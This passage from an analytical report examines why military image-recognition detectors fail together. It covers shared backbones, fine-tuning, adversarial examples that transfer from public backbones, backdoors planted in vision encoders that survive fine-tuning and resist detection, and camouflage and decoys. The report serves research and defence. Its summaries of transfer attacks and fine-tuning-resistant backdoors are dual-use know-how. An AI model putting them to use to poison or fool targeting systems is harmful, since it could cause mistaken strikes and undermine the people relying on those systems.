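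Unclear pictures explain another part. One of the face datasets, FER+, includes ten people's judgements of each picture, and Toups and colleagues found that the three services failed together more often on faces that people disagreed about. All three also failed on some faces that nearly everyone agreed about. On the skin lesions, the two models failed together more often than independence predicts when both dermatologists were wrong, but not when both were right.

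Toups and colleagues also calculated that uneven difficulty could explain all the overlap in their eleven datasets only if about a quarter of the inputs were around 3.5 times as hard as the average, which they considered extreme. It might not be extreme for targeting, because camouflage is meant to create such differences. In the earlier example of launchers under tarpaulins, a tenth of the launchers were about eight times as hard as the average.

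Models can also learn to recognize some pictures they now get wrong. Li and colleagues took a large model that did badly on their distorted pictures and trained it further on 336,000 other pictures with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on pictures made of tiles, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures partly covered by stickers. The pictures therefore contained enough information, but the model had not been trained enough on such distortions. Li and colleagues think the retrained model probably used cues that people would not, and they do not recommend such training as a general way to make models robust. But if launchers under tarpaulins are hard to recognize mainly because training sets contain few of them, two armies could reduce their joint misses by collecting more pictures of them.

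The best evidence for images that every system gets wrong comes from aerial imagery, although it concerns crops. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model, from a simple linear method and a random forest to a transformer, to assign each pixel in one hyperspectral image of farmland to one of 16 types of land cover. The image records 204 narrow bands of light for every pixel. The researchers kept the test pixels apart from the training pixels so that no model could benefit from near-identical neighbours.

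The sets of pixels that two models got wrong had an average overlap of 0.471, or 0.537 among the four best models. All ten models got 1,779 of the 39,191 test pixels wrong. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such pixel would be expected, even if each model had been wrong on 30% of the pixels. Fewer pixels were misclassified by six models than by any smaller number, but the count rose again at nine and ten, so there was a distinct group of pixels that nearly every model got wrong. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the training from five random starts, all ten models got the same 1,156 pixels wrong every time.

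Of the wrong answers on the 1,779 pixels, 83% labelled class 8 as class 15. Faghih and colleagues concluded that the two classes look too similar in the recorded light for any of the models to separate. That is plausible, but all ten models learned from the same few thousand labelled pixels. There were also 14,842 errors in that direction and only 424 in the other, and if the classes were simply indistinguishable, one might expect a more even split. The imbalance may partly reflect which areas of the fields happened to be in the training set, and finding out would require training the models on other pixels.

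The 2021 study tested two predictions of the shortcut explanation. If models pick up the same cues from the same data, then changing the data should reduce κ more than changing the design, and the table above shows that it did. A flexible design such as the transformer should also learn the same shortcuts as ResNet-50, while a very restricted one such as BagNet-9 could not. The transformer did agree with ResNet-50 more than BagNet-9 did on all five kinds of picture, though the gap was small (0.48 against 0.44) on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that the hypothesis could still be wrong. Differences in accuracy may also account for some of BagNet-9's low scores.

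In Shaya's radar experiment, a network could often identify vehicles in familiar scenes from the background alone. Two companies that trained on the same scenes would probably both learn to use the background, even if their models had different designs.

Recent work on vision-language models leaves open whether shared errors come from the test cases or from similar model components. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes six cases in which three separately trained models gave the same confident wrong answer and seemed to ignore the picture, although they encoded pictures differently. It treats this as a sign that the cause lies in the cases themselves. But the six were chosen because all three models had failed on them, so they cannot show how common this is. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that the Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 families fail at spatial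 tasks in similar ways, although their language components are built differently. Similar image-processing components could in principle explain this result, since developing two models separately does not rule out such similarity.

The evidence suggests that both causes contribute, and that the training data account for much of the overlap in errors on altered photographs. Finding out whether the data caused the farm truck error would require training a detector on pictures that include trucks loaded with pipes. If it then recognised them, the original error came from the data, even if the truck had seemed hard to identify.

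### Detectors and overhead images

All the results so far concern systems that give one answer per picture, pixel or question. A detector can also miss an object, put the box in the wrong place or report something that is not there, so joint failure needs a more careful definition for detectors. For drone and radar images, no published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to count the targets that several detectors all miss. It is less clear whether anyone has done this for infrared images.

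Some recent studies test many detectors on the same overhead images, but they report accuracy, not how much the detectors' errors overlap. *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) trained twenty detectors on very large drone images, all starting from weights pretrained on MS COCO. Their scores were close for cars, but average precision for trucks ranged from 0 to 0.466. This is some evidence that pretraining does not fix what a detector can do, but the study does not show whether the better detectors missed the same trucks.

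The joint misses in the other study, *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), are almost no evidence about whether the detectors' errors were related. The study tested detectors that search for whatever object a user names in words. The best at finding objects, OWLv2, found 24.7% of them, more than all the others combined, so the detectors together found less than half. But the others found only 0.3% to 3.9% each, and detectors that poor on aerial images would together miss well over half of the objects even if their errors were independent.

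*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) applies N-version programming to detectors and provides a suitable measure of how much their errors overlap. For each image, it calculates the proportion of results that every detector got wrong, then averages this over the images and subtracts the average from 1, so a higher score means less overlap. The calculation needs only the detectors' outputs on a common set of labelled images. The twenty detectors in the drone study ran on such a set, so researchers could calculate the overlap in their truck errors without training anything new.

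## Whether a shared backbone or dataset adds to common errors

Models that different teams train separately make many of the same errors, so when two armies' detectors built on the same backbone fail together, the backbone may contribute little. To measure what sharing adds, researchers have to control what the models have in common and compare their errors. Several groups have done this with financial records, faces, medical scans and everyday photographs, but none used military images.

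### Training on the same sample

Bommasani and colleagues first tested the effect of sharing training data. Using American census data on 3.6 million people, they trained a separate model to predict each of several facts about a person, including whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from its own sample of the same size from the same source. The researchers tried four kinds of model, with 25 trials at each sample size, and repeated the test on 1,000 German credit contracts and the records of 21,790 American law students.

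The two versions had almost identical error rates, but models trained on the same sample generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. In some cases separate samples led to as much joint failure or more, partly because so few people are failed by every model that the counts are unstable. The two versions became more alike as the samples grew. When Bommasani and colleagues compared racial groups instead of individuals in the census data, H stayed close to 1. An alliance that compared its detectors only by their error rates on each class of vehicle could similarly miss that they fail on the same vehicles.

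These models predicted different facts about the same person, whereas two armies' models would be looking for the same launcher. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on the same task, outlining the optic cup, a hollow in the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. Each model's training left out one fifth of the images, so any two models shared either all or three-quarters of their training images. The researchers scored each predicted outline from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the reference outline. Across 95 test images, the scores of models with identical training images had a correlation of 0.825, compared with 0.758 for models that shared three-quarters of them. A similar test on heart scans gave 0.957 and 0.894. Sharing the last quarter of the training images therefore slightly raised a correlation that was already high.

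### Starting from the same pretrained model

In their second experiment, Bommasani and colleagues used photographs of celebrities to train one model to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces. They built each pair of models in three ways: by linear probing on CLIP, by fine-tuning all of CLIP, and by training models of the same design from scratch. They expected the most joint failure from linear probing, because it leaves the shared weights unchanged, and the least from training from scratch.

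The models trained from scratch failed together the most, followed by the linear probes and then the fine-tuned models. The prediction was therefore right about the order of the two methods that used CLIP but wrong about training from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch picked up the peculiarities of the celebrity photographs because they had learned from nothing else. CLIP had already learned from a far larger set of internet images, which may have kept the models built on it from doing the same. If so, the models trained from scratch also had a shared source of error, because they all learned from the same photographs.

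The result is also hard to apply to targeting because the two models had different tasks. Hair may hide an earring and a collar may hide a necklace, but these are separate problems even in the same photograph. Two armies looking for the same launcher have the same problem in each picture, and a backbone that represents launchers badly would affect both.

A similar test on text suggests that the number of shared weights is a poor guide to how much systems fail together. Bommasani and colleagues adapted one language model to four tasks. Linear probing again led to more joint failure than fine-tuning, but a third method, which left 99.92% of the weights unchanged, led to about as much joint failure as full fine-tuning. The team could measure joint failure only by comparing groups of texts that mentioned men, women or neither, because the four tasks had no texts in common.

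Later work on models with a common base points more clearly towards shared errors, though some of it measures only average error rates. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) used several public backbones to build classifiers for four image collections, one of them satellite photographs of land. A backbone that did well on one collection tended to do well on the others. For example, the VGG backbones had lower error rates than the ResNets on all four. This correlation does not show that two classifiers with the same backbone fail on the same image. For images, the paper's "fine-tuning" meant training one added layer on top of the backbone, which is closer to linear probing.

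*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared errors image by image in networks trained on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick drawings. Some networks were fine-tuned from weights pretrained on ImageNet, while others were trained from scratch, starting from random weights. Two fine-tuned networks got the same images right or wrong more often than a fine-tuned network paired with one trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks also stayed close to their starting weights. On clip art, the distance between the weights of two fine-tuned networks was 178, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned networks produced a network that still worked well, but averaging two networks trained from scratch did not.

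This experiment does not isolate the effect of the backbone, because both networks were fine-tuned on the same new images. The pretrained networks were also more accurate, and two networks that make fewer errors have fewer chances to disagree. Language models are a more extreme example, though again from a different kind of task. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, a vision model and the related text-only model, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

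The most direct measurements come from Choi and colleagues' main experiment. They froze 17 public pretrained models and trained a small final layer on each to outline polyps, heart chambers, brain tumours and parts of the optic nerve. They did this four times per backbone, with different random starts. The table gives the average correlation between two models' scores on the same images, and the lowest and highest values across the five tasks.

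| Pair of models | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|
| Same frozen backbone, separately trained final layers | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Different backbones from the same family, such as two sizes of CLIP | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| Backbones from different families | 0.19 to 0.65 |

Choi and colleagues also counted failures, which they defined as scores in the bottom third. In a smaller set of 11 backbones, κ was 0.33 to 0.58 higher for pairs of models with the same or a closely related backbone than for other pairs. Differences in image difficulty do not seem to explain this gap. In an exploratory check, they estimated each image's difficulty from the scores of models in other families and removed its effect, and the gap grew on every task. No published experiment comes much closer to measuring S, the joint failure that comes from sharing.

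But the final layers were tiny and trained on identical images, so near-identical errors are unsurprising. Two armies would normally train on different images labeled by different people, and the experiment did not test that case.

Fine-tuning the whole network made models with different backbones more alike. On the optic cup, the correlation between these models rose from 0.31 with frozen backbones to 0.58 or 0.66 after fine-tuning, depending on the learning rate. The correlation between models with the same or a closely related backbone stayed at about 0.87. Four different frozen backbones offered as much variety as 2.4 independent models, which fell to about 1.7 after fine-tuning. On polyps, this figure started at 1.6 and barely changed. The optic cup models probably became more alike because they all learned from the same images, and fine-tuning let those images influence every layer.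 If so, allies who choose different backbones for variety could lose much of it by fine-tuning them on one pooled dataset.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

The persistence premise holds that common errors survive each army's own training. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested this by planting a bias in a backbone. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a network on the result, and adapted it to other tasks whose training pictures had no yellow squares. Adding the square to a test picture then turned right answers into wrong ones more often than it did for a network with a clean backbone. Fine-tuning every layer, rather than training only the last one, weakened the effect but did not remove it.

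They next tried to remove the habit by adding squares at random to the new training pictures, so that a square no longer predicted anything. This worked when they fine-tuned the whole network, but only partly worked when they kept the backbone frozen.

In a simple linear model, each training step changes the weights only in proportion to the picture just processed. If no picture in the new training set contains a certain feature, training doesn't change the model's response to it. Deep networks are more complicated, but similar reasoning applies if a backbone responds to the farm truck's irrigation pipes as it does to launch tubes. If an army's own images contain nothing like a load of pipes, this reasoning suggests that fine-tuning would do little to change that response.

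Biases that nobody planted also carried over to adapted networks. ImageNet has a category for tennis balls, and networks trained on it associate round yellow shapes with that category. Salman and colleagues adapted such a network to CIFAR-10, a small dataset of animal and vehicle images with no tennis balls. Pasting a round yellow shape onto the test images skewed the adapted network's answers, even after full fine-tuning, but had no such effect on networks trained only on CIFAR-10. In another test, a backbone was trained on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. After fine-tuning on images without people, the network was still highly sensitive to whether a person was present.

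These experiments examined one adapted network at a time. One can reasonably infer that two networks adapted from the same backbone would both be wrong about the same picture, but Salman and colleagues did not count joint failures.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) were more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They also found that fine-tuned models can inherit a backbone's biases, but fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data corrected them, often with almost no loss in performance. This is compatible with what Salman and colleagues found when they fine-tuned every layer on data that contradicted the bias. In both cases the researchers knew which bias they were looking for. An army that knew its detector confused pipes with launch tubes could add pictures of pipes to the fine-tuning data, but it may learn of the confusion only after a mistaken strike.

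Most research on inherited biases concerns language models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a review, lists Salman and colleagues as the exception in computer vision, though Wang and Russakovsky also worked on images. The review recommends correcting biases in the pretrained model to reduce what passes to the models built on it. An advantage of sharing a backbone is therefore that one correction could help every army that uses it, provided each then updates its detector.

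### Missing examples and bad luck in training

Whether two armies can avoid a common error by training separately depends on what caused the error. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether developers with a single dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. They distinguished errors that occur because the data contain nothing that would teach the right answer from errors that occur because random choices in training, such as the starting weights, turned out badly despite adequate data. Retraining on the same data can correct only the second kind.

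Suppose that one type of launcher appears in 1 of every 10,000 images, and that an army needs 20,000 images to train a detector. The chance that a random set of n images contains no such launcher is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

which is 13.5% for 20,000 images. If two armies train on one shared set, there is a 13.5% chance that neither detector has ever seen the launcher, and no amount of retraining will help. If each army collects its own 20,000 images, the chance that both sets lack the launcher is 13.5% × 13.5%, or 1.8%.

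The improvement comes from the extra images, not from keeping the datasets separate. One pooled set of 40,000 images would also have a 1.8% chance of lacking the launcher, and separate sets add a 23% chance that exactly one army lacks it. Sharing does harm here only if it leads the armies to collect fewer images in total.

Suppose also that a detector always misses the launcher if its training set lacked it, and that, through bad luck in training, 30% of runs produce a detector that misses the launcher even though the training set included it.

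| Arrangement | Chance that both armies miss the launcher |
|---|---|
| Both use one detector, trained on 20,000 images | 39.5% |
| Each trains its own detector on the same 20,000 images | 21.3% |
| Each trains its own detector on its own 20,000 images | 15.6% |
| Each trains its own detector on the same pooled 40,000 images | 10.7% |

The difference between the first two rows is the effect of retraining. Retraining cannot bring the figure below 13.5%, which is the chance that the shared dataset lacks the launcher.

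Cohen and colleagues proved that no training method avoids this limit in general. In their proof, one of many types is the target, and the training set happens not to include it. The models see only non-targets, so they cannot distinguish the target from the other types they have not seen. A model could guess, but it can flag only a few unseen types without becoming inaccurate overall. Even several models guessing differently will together cover less than half of the unseen types, so more often than not they all miss the target. Making this joint failure rarer takes more data, about 23,000 more images for each tenfold reduction in the launcher example.

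Cohen and colleagues also proved a limit on shared failures when errors come from chance in training, but it gives little help to two armies. It covers training methods whose answer on a given input depends mostly on random choices made in training and only slightly on which sample they received. If a single run fails on an input with probability q, and a different sample changes the answer with probability at most ρ, then for most samples the chance that k runs on the same data all fail is at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ. With q = 10% and ρ = 1%, the limit is 9% for two detectors, hardly better than the 10% for one, and 0.2% for five. Such methods also need much more data, and they conclude that when only a few models are needed, giving each its own part of the data is usually more efficient.

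Under idealised conditions, including perfect labels, two models trained on separate halves of a fixed pool of data can fail together less often than one model trained on the whole pool and used twice. In the launcher example, detectors trained on separate halves of a 40,000-image pool both fail 15.6% of the time, compared with 31.3% for one detector trained on the whole pool and copied to both armies. Two detectors trained separately on the whole pool do better still, at 10.7%, but only because the example assumes that chance affects them independently.

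Real collections would probably do worse than these figures, because a drone that films one truck for several seconds produces dozens of nearly identical frames. If 20,000 images come from 1,000 encounters and the launcher appears in 1 encounter in 10,000, one set lacks it 90% of the time and two separate sets both lack it 82% of the time. One example may also be too few. If a detector needs at least five, two armies with 20,000 separate images each would both fall short about 90% of the time, while a pooled set of 40,000 would fall short 63% of the time, which favours pooling. The calculation also assumes that each image has the same chance of showing the launcher. If neither army has filmed the region where an enemy uses it, collecting separately will not help.

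Eckhardt and Lee's argument about differences between inputs also applies to differences between backbones. Suppose half of the available backbones represent pipes and launch tubes so similarly that detectors built on them mislabel the farm truck 50% of the time, while detectors built on the other half do so 2% of the time. If each army picks a backbone at random, each mislabels the truck 26% of the time, and both do so 6.8% of the time. If they share one randomly chosen backbone, both mislabel it 12.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues show that sharing a backbone can never lower the average rate of shared errors and raises it whenever backbones differ in how often they lead to the error. They add that repeating only the fine-tuning cannot generally repair a blind spot in the backbone.

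### Four choices for an army

Cohen and colleagues' distinction helps compare how two armies might build their detectors. The table separates what researchers have measured from the assumptions needed to apply those measurements to targeting.

| Choice made by both armies | Closest measurement | What is extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Same frozen backbone, own final classifier | Almost identical errors on medical images, with the same training images | That errors stay similar when each army trains on its own images |
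| Same backbone, all layers fine-tuned on pooled images | Strongly correlated scores on medical images; fewer disagreements on X-rays and drawings | That vehicle detectors behave in the same way |
| Same backbone, all layers fine-tuned on own images | Inherited habits survive unless the new images contradict them | How often two such detectors fail together |
| Separate backbones and separate images | On everyday photographs, models that differ in data and training objective have the least similar errors | That the armies' own models would be accurate enough |

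When armies share a frozen backbone, each retrains only the final classifier. Retraining can correct chance errors in the classifier but not a blind spot in the backbone. The evidence that sharing adds to common errors is strongest for frozen backbones, which are also the cheapest option for an army with few labelled images.

Fine-tuning every layer can remove such a blind spot, but if the pooled images include no trucks carrying pipes, both armies have the same gap in their data as well as the same backbone. Retraining on more images would not remove a mistake that follows from shared labelling rules.

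If two armies fine-tune a common backbone on their own images, each has a separate chance of including the truck. The backbone then matters most for scenes that neither army has collected, because both detectors rely there on what it learned in pretraining. They might even give the same wrong label. This is an inference from Salman and colleagues' work on single networks. None of the studies above tests it by comparing two detectors fully fine-tuned from a common backbone on separate images for the same task. Those studies also leave out deliberate attacks on the backbone, some of which survive fine-tuning.

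Systems built separately have no shared backbone to cause common errors, but they can still fail together if they are trained on the same images. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found the least similar errors among models that differed in both data and training objective. When Choi and colleagues trained networks from random weights on the same medical images, two networks of the same design were still more alike than two of different designs. Bommasani and colleagues' models trained from scratch on one set of faces failed together more than those built on CLIP. Two small armies that reject foreign backbones but train on the same small set of photographs could end up with more errors in common than before.

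Armies that give up a common backbone could also end up with worse detectors. Suppose two armies with a common backbone each miss 10% of launchers, including 8% that both miss. Without it, each misses 20%, and the correlation between their errors falls from 0.78 to 0.3. The share of launchers that both miss would still rise slightly, from 8% to 8.8%.

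## Deliberate attacks on a shared component

The error rates measured so far describe inputs that turn up by chance. An enemy chooses how its launchers look and where they stand, and the joint failure rate depends on that choice:

joint failure rate = Σ p(x) × A(x) × B(x)

Here p(x) is how often the two armies meet input x. A(x) and B(x) are 1 if that army's detector fails on x, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each detector misses 10% of launchers, but they both miss only the 1 in 1,000 that are under striped nets. H is then 0.1, so they fail together a tenth as often as they would if their errors were independent. If the enemy learns of this and puts striped nets over all its launchers, p(x) changes and both armies miss every launcher, even though the detectors are the same.

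Average overlap on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to safety under attack, because the enemy needs only one shared weakness that it can find and reproduce in the field. A public backbone makes such a weakness much easier to find. The enemy can download the backbone and experiment in private for as long as it likes, whereas testing a secret detector means driving trucks past it and seeing which ones draw fire. The enemy can then try whatever it finds on every system built from that backbone.

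### What the backbone gives away

A classifier in effect divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each label. Small, deliberate changes can push a picture across a border, so that the classifier labels a launcher as a lorry. If a second classifier has a border in nearly the same place, the same changes make it mislabel the picture too. This is called transfer, and it should be easier between classifiers adapted from the same backbone, because they probably share many borders.

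In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested whether pictures altered using one model also fool other models built on the same backbone. They made about 20,000 comparisons among 352 classifiers of everyday pictures, adapted from 21 families of public backbones. Pictures altered using only the downloaded backbone fooled the adapted models nearly as often as pictures prepared with full access to the model under attack.

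A further test with one backbone compared an attacker who had only its public weights with one who knew everything about how the developers had adapted the target, except the resulting weights, and trained a near copy. On average, the attacker with only the public weights did at least as well. An army that hides its training images and methods but uses a well-known backbone may therefore be hiding the less useful information. The enemy still has to know or guess which backbone it is, but only a few public ones are popular enough to be likely guesses.

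Fine-tuning the whole network substantially weakened attacks prepared on other adapted models, but attacks prepared on the original backbone stayed effective. Attacks prepared on adapted models were also less effective on specialised collections, such as breeds of pet, than on general ones, which may help armies with specialised military images. Arakelyan and colleagues also report that attackers who know the backbone do better than those who know nothing about the target. That comparison is weak because they allowed the uninformed attacker ten tries per picture, and they say such attacks usually need 1,000 to 100,000.

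### Attacks on overhead images

Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, ran a similar test on aerial photographs of places such as harbours, runways and storage tanks. They took four public backbones pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only the last layers. They made the image alterations using the backbones and ordinary photographs, with no aerial images. When the classifier used the same backbone as the one used to make the alterations, its average accuracy fell from 92% to 18% on one collection and from 89% to 9% on another.

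The same alterations also cut the accuracy of classifiers with other backbones, by 48 percentage points on the first collection and 60 on the second. Sharing a backbone added roughly 27 and 20 points to these already severe losses. However, most of the other backbones had also been trained on ImageNet, so the classifiers were not independent of one another. The test also provides little evidence about fully fine-tuned systems.

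The test closest to military targets used satellite pictures of 42 types of ship, including aircraft carriers and destroyers, and 20 types of aircraft. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, trained six networks on each set. On the ships, pictures altered with an established method to fool one network also fooled four networks of other designs between 50% and 87% of the time. On the aircraft, their own method fooled the other networks about 90% of the time on average. All the networks had learned from the same training pictures, so two armies that pooled their images might be this exposed even if their networks had different designs, while armies that trained on separate images might be less exposed.

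*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) came closer to separating these causes. The researchers trained 60 detectors of faked faces, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They then tried to make fakes pass as real, which corresponds to hiding a launcher. The table shows how many percentage points each shared feature added to the success rate, with the other features held constant. The researchers used two attack methods and designed one of them, CW-EOT, to survive small rotations, shifts and noise.

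| What the two detectors had in common | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | 22 | 13 |
| Pretraining | 9 | 21 |
| Training images | 3 | 19 |
| Broad type of design only | 4 | 7 |

Two armies that choose different network designs but start from the same pretraining data would still share much of their exposure, at least to the second method. That method may be the better guide if alterations in the field must also survive changes of angle and position, though nobody tested it on physical objects here.

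Average transfer was low, at 7% for AutoAttack and 20% for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues then counted an attack as successful if any available version of a picture fooled the target. They excluded versions prepared on detectors with the target's design or its full training set, but kept those from detectors with the same pretraining. The success rate rose to 64%. This is an upper limit, because it assumes the attacker has 60 to 80 versions of each picture and uses the best one. An enemy that can't see the detector's output would not know which to choose.

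### From altered pixels to painted trucks

An enemy crew hiding a launcher gets one attempt, so a high average success rate may not reassure it. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue on these grounds that researchers have exaggerated the threat from attacks that transfer between models. A spy who must walk past an airport's face-recognition camera, for example, will not accept an 80% chance of success. To test whether an attacker could do better than rely on the average, they trained 100 classifiers of handwritten digits with the same design, data and procedure but different random starting weights. They concluded that without the target's weights, it is practically impossible to predict whether a particular altered picture will fool it. The success rate also varied far more between original pictures than between different alterations of one picture.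 A crew that can't choose the angle from which a drone will film its launcher has even less information for predicting success.

The objection is strong when failure would have serious consequences for the enemy, but weaker when the enemy is hiding hundreds of cheap vehicles and is content if most escape. It may also be weaker when the target detector is adapted from a public model, because anyone can download its starting weights. In the digit experiment, the attacker could not know the target's random starting weights, and Katzir and Elovici did not test a target adapted from a public model.

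A more basic objection is that nearly all these experiments changed pixels in a file. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research institute RAND, that an enemy able to alter images inside a military network could do more destructive things there. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes ordinary cyber attacks on AI systems as often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker has access. Without that access, the enemy has to change the object itself, with paint, stickers or reflective surfaces.

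Zhang and colleagues considered a scenario in which an American force looks for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted radio signals. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, because such attacks require a lot of knowledge and cheaper methods often work better. Combining sensors reduces the risk further. A pattern that causes errors in a camera's backbone may not affect a radar, so this defence would work even if two allies used the same backbone for their cameras.

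In a small test by the same team, keeping the model secret gave less protection than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple network that sorted small images into ten classes with 73% accuracy. An attacker with the network's weights cut its accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither its training data nor its design cut it to 18%. Blurring the second attacker's own training images, to imitate a different sensor or resolution, raised accuracy only to 20%. These were digital attacks on a toy problem, which Zhang and colleagues present as an illustration. A blurred photograph is also much closer to a sharp one than a radar image is.

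### Faults planted at the source

An enemy that can tamper with a backbone or dataset before others adopt it can create a common weakness instead of having to find one. Researchers call this kind of weakness a backdoor or Trojan. The model behaves normally until a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, appears in the image.

Fine-tuning used to be a fairly good defence against backdoors. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, report that earlier backdoors often failed when the user retrained every layer, with the success rate of one falling from 99% to 0%. They then built one that survives this retraining. In the test most relevant to targeting, they planted it using one collection of overhead images, and the victim then fine-tuned the whole network on clean images from another. Afterwards the trigger made the classifier label other scenes as "parking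 lot" 87% of the time with a ResNet-50 backbone, 49% with CLIP and 40% with DINOv2, another public model. Without the trigger, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time, so an army testing on ordinary images would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Two other studies found that planted behaviour persists after fine-tuning. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports a 94% success rate in a CLIP model after three passes over 30,000 clean, general photographs, a milder change than adapting a model to find launchers. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tested models that control robots from camera images and instructions. After users fine-tuned the models on clean data, the backdoor still worked about 80% of the time on real-world robot tasks, compared with 37% for an earlier method. This is some evidence that the problem extends beyond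 image files.

The attacker does need to anticipate the task. When Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor for reading house numbers and tested it on handwritten digits, its success rate fell from 45% to 1%. This limit would give less protection to predictable applications, and an enemy can easily predict that armies will look for tanks and launchers.

Finding a backdoor in a finished model is difficult. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied the problem in its TrojAI programme, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. One approach looks for unusual statistical patterns in the model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has other models for comparison, but it performs worse on large ones. The other approach tries to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger. It was arguably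 more successful in the programme's tests, but it needs much more computing. Methods developed for one kind of AI often failed on another, and detectors were sensitive to details such as training settings.

Removal was harder still. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can reduce the threat but can't be certain that a model is clean. Jin and colleagues' results fit this. Removing inactive neurons from one fine-tuned model lowered the trigger's success from 87% to 20%, but also lowered accuracy from 93% to 62%. When they fine-tuned the model again to recover the accuracy, the trigger's success rose to 48%. Of the seven defences they tried, only one worked well. It flagged all five compromised models and cut the trigger's success to 2%, but it is specific to CLIP models, so an army with another backbone would need a different tool.

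Defences against data tampering are less well studied, since TrojAI concentrated on finished models. A single supplier that labels images for several programmes, as under the American Sequoia contract, would be an attractive place to tamper, because one corrupted set of labels could reach several detectors. All the evidence here of successfully planted backdoors comes from laboratories, not from fielded targeting systems.

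### Decoys and camouflage

Older forms of deception need no access to any model. A tarpaulin over a launcher hides it from many camera-based detectors, whoever built them. In the earlier example, two unrelated detectors both missed 6.8% of launchers when a tenth were under tarpaulins, and would both miss 67% if all were covered. A pattern tailored to a shared backbone would have to work enough better than a tarpaulin to justify the effort of developing it.

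A good decoy works differently, because it exploits a detector's competence. If an inflatable launcher looks exactly like a real one from above, every good detector with the same kind of sensor will report it. Two armies that share no models, datasets or vendors would then have the same false positive. A different kind of sensor may expose the decoy, for instance a thermal one if the decoy lacks the heat of an engine. Zhang and colleagues note that many false alarms could exhaust the people who check detections, until the force has to ignore the software. They left decoys for later work, so their reassuring conclusion covers only attempts to hide.

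Hiding has an advantage over decoys regardless of the backbone, because people in their scenario check only what the software reports. An analyst might recognise a decoy but would never see the picture in which the software missed a launcher, so a pattern that hides a launcher could work even if it would not fool a person.

Some deceptions take more knowledge of the model than hiding a target under a tarpaulin, but less than tailoring a pattern to it. Reese and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier of facilities that has learned to associate football pitches with schoolyards, because military bases in its training images seldom had one. An enemy could build a pitch on its base so that the classifier labels it a school. The enemy would not need the model's weights, only a guess about what the training images had in common. Two allies that trained on the same images would probably both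 be deceived, even if their models had different backbones. Reese and colleagues call such unplanned weaknesses natural vulnerabilities. They searched clean traffic-sign models for small patches that worked like planted triggers and found some. None succeeded more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked.

### Sharing with allies and sharing with enemies

Allies that share a backbone are each about as exposed as the least careful of them. If an enemy captures one army's drone and extracts the detector, it has full access to a model closely related to the other armies' detectors. If the armies froze the backbone and retrained only the final classifier, this may be nearly as useful to the enemy as capturing every army's detector. If each army fine-tuned the whole network on its own images, the enemy would learn less, though the tests on public backbones suggest it would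 still learn something useful.

Different pretraining data or a different kind of sensor would probably reduce this exposure more than a different vendor or network design. Zhang and colleagues also considered having a force split its training data, build a model from each part and keep spares in case the enemy steals the one in use. They judged that this generally does more harm than good, because each model learns from less data and is weaker.

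Sharing also has a defensive advantage. Zhang and colleagues point to radar and radio jamming in the Second World War, where the side that was faster to notice and replace a defeated system gained the upper hand. They estimate that a finished software update can take hours to deploy, but noticing the attack depends partly on luck. Several armies using one backbone have more chances to notice an attack, and they could also inspect the backbone together before adopting it. In TrojAI, combining detection tools from different teams worked better on the test data than combining tools from one team, although the gain was less consistent on data held back for a final check.

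Opposing armies can build on the same public backbone without either knowing it. If a paint scheme then hides a truck from one army's own drones, it has a reasonable chance of hiding the truck from the other's, and each army can check this at home without risk. Neither side gains an obvious edge unless one adapts its model more thoroughly or has better sensors to fall back on. A planted fault would favor the side that planted it, because only that side would know the trigger. An army therefore has more to fear from a backbone that its enemy's companies published than from one that both sides downloaded from a third party.

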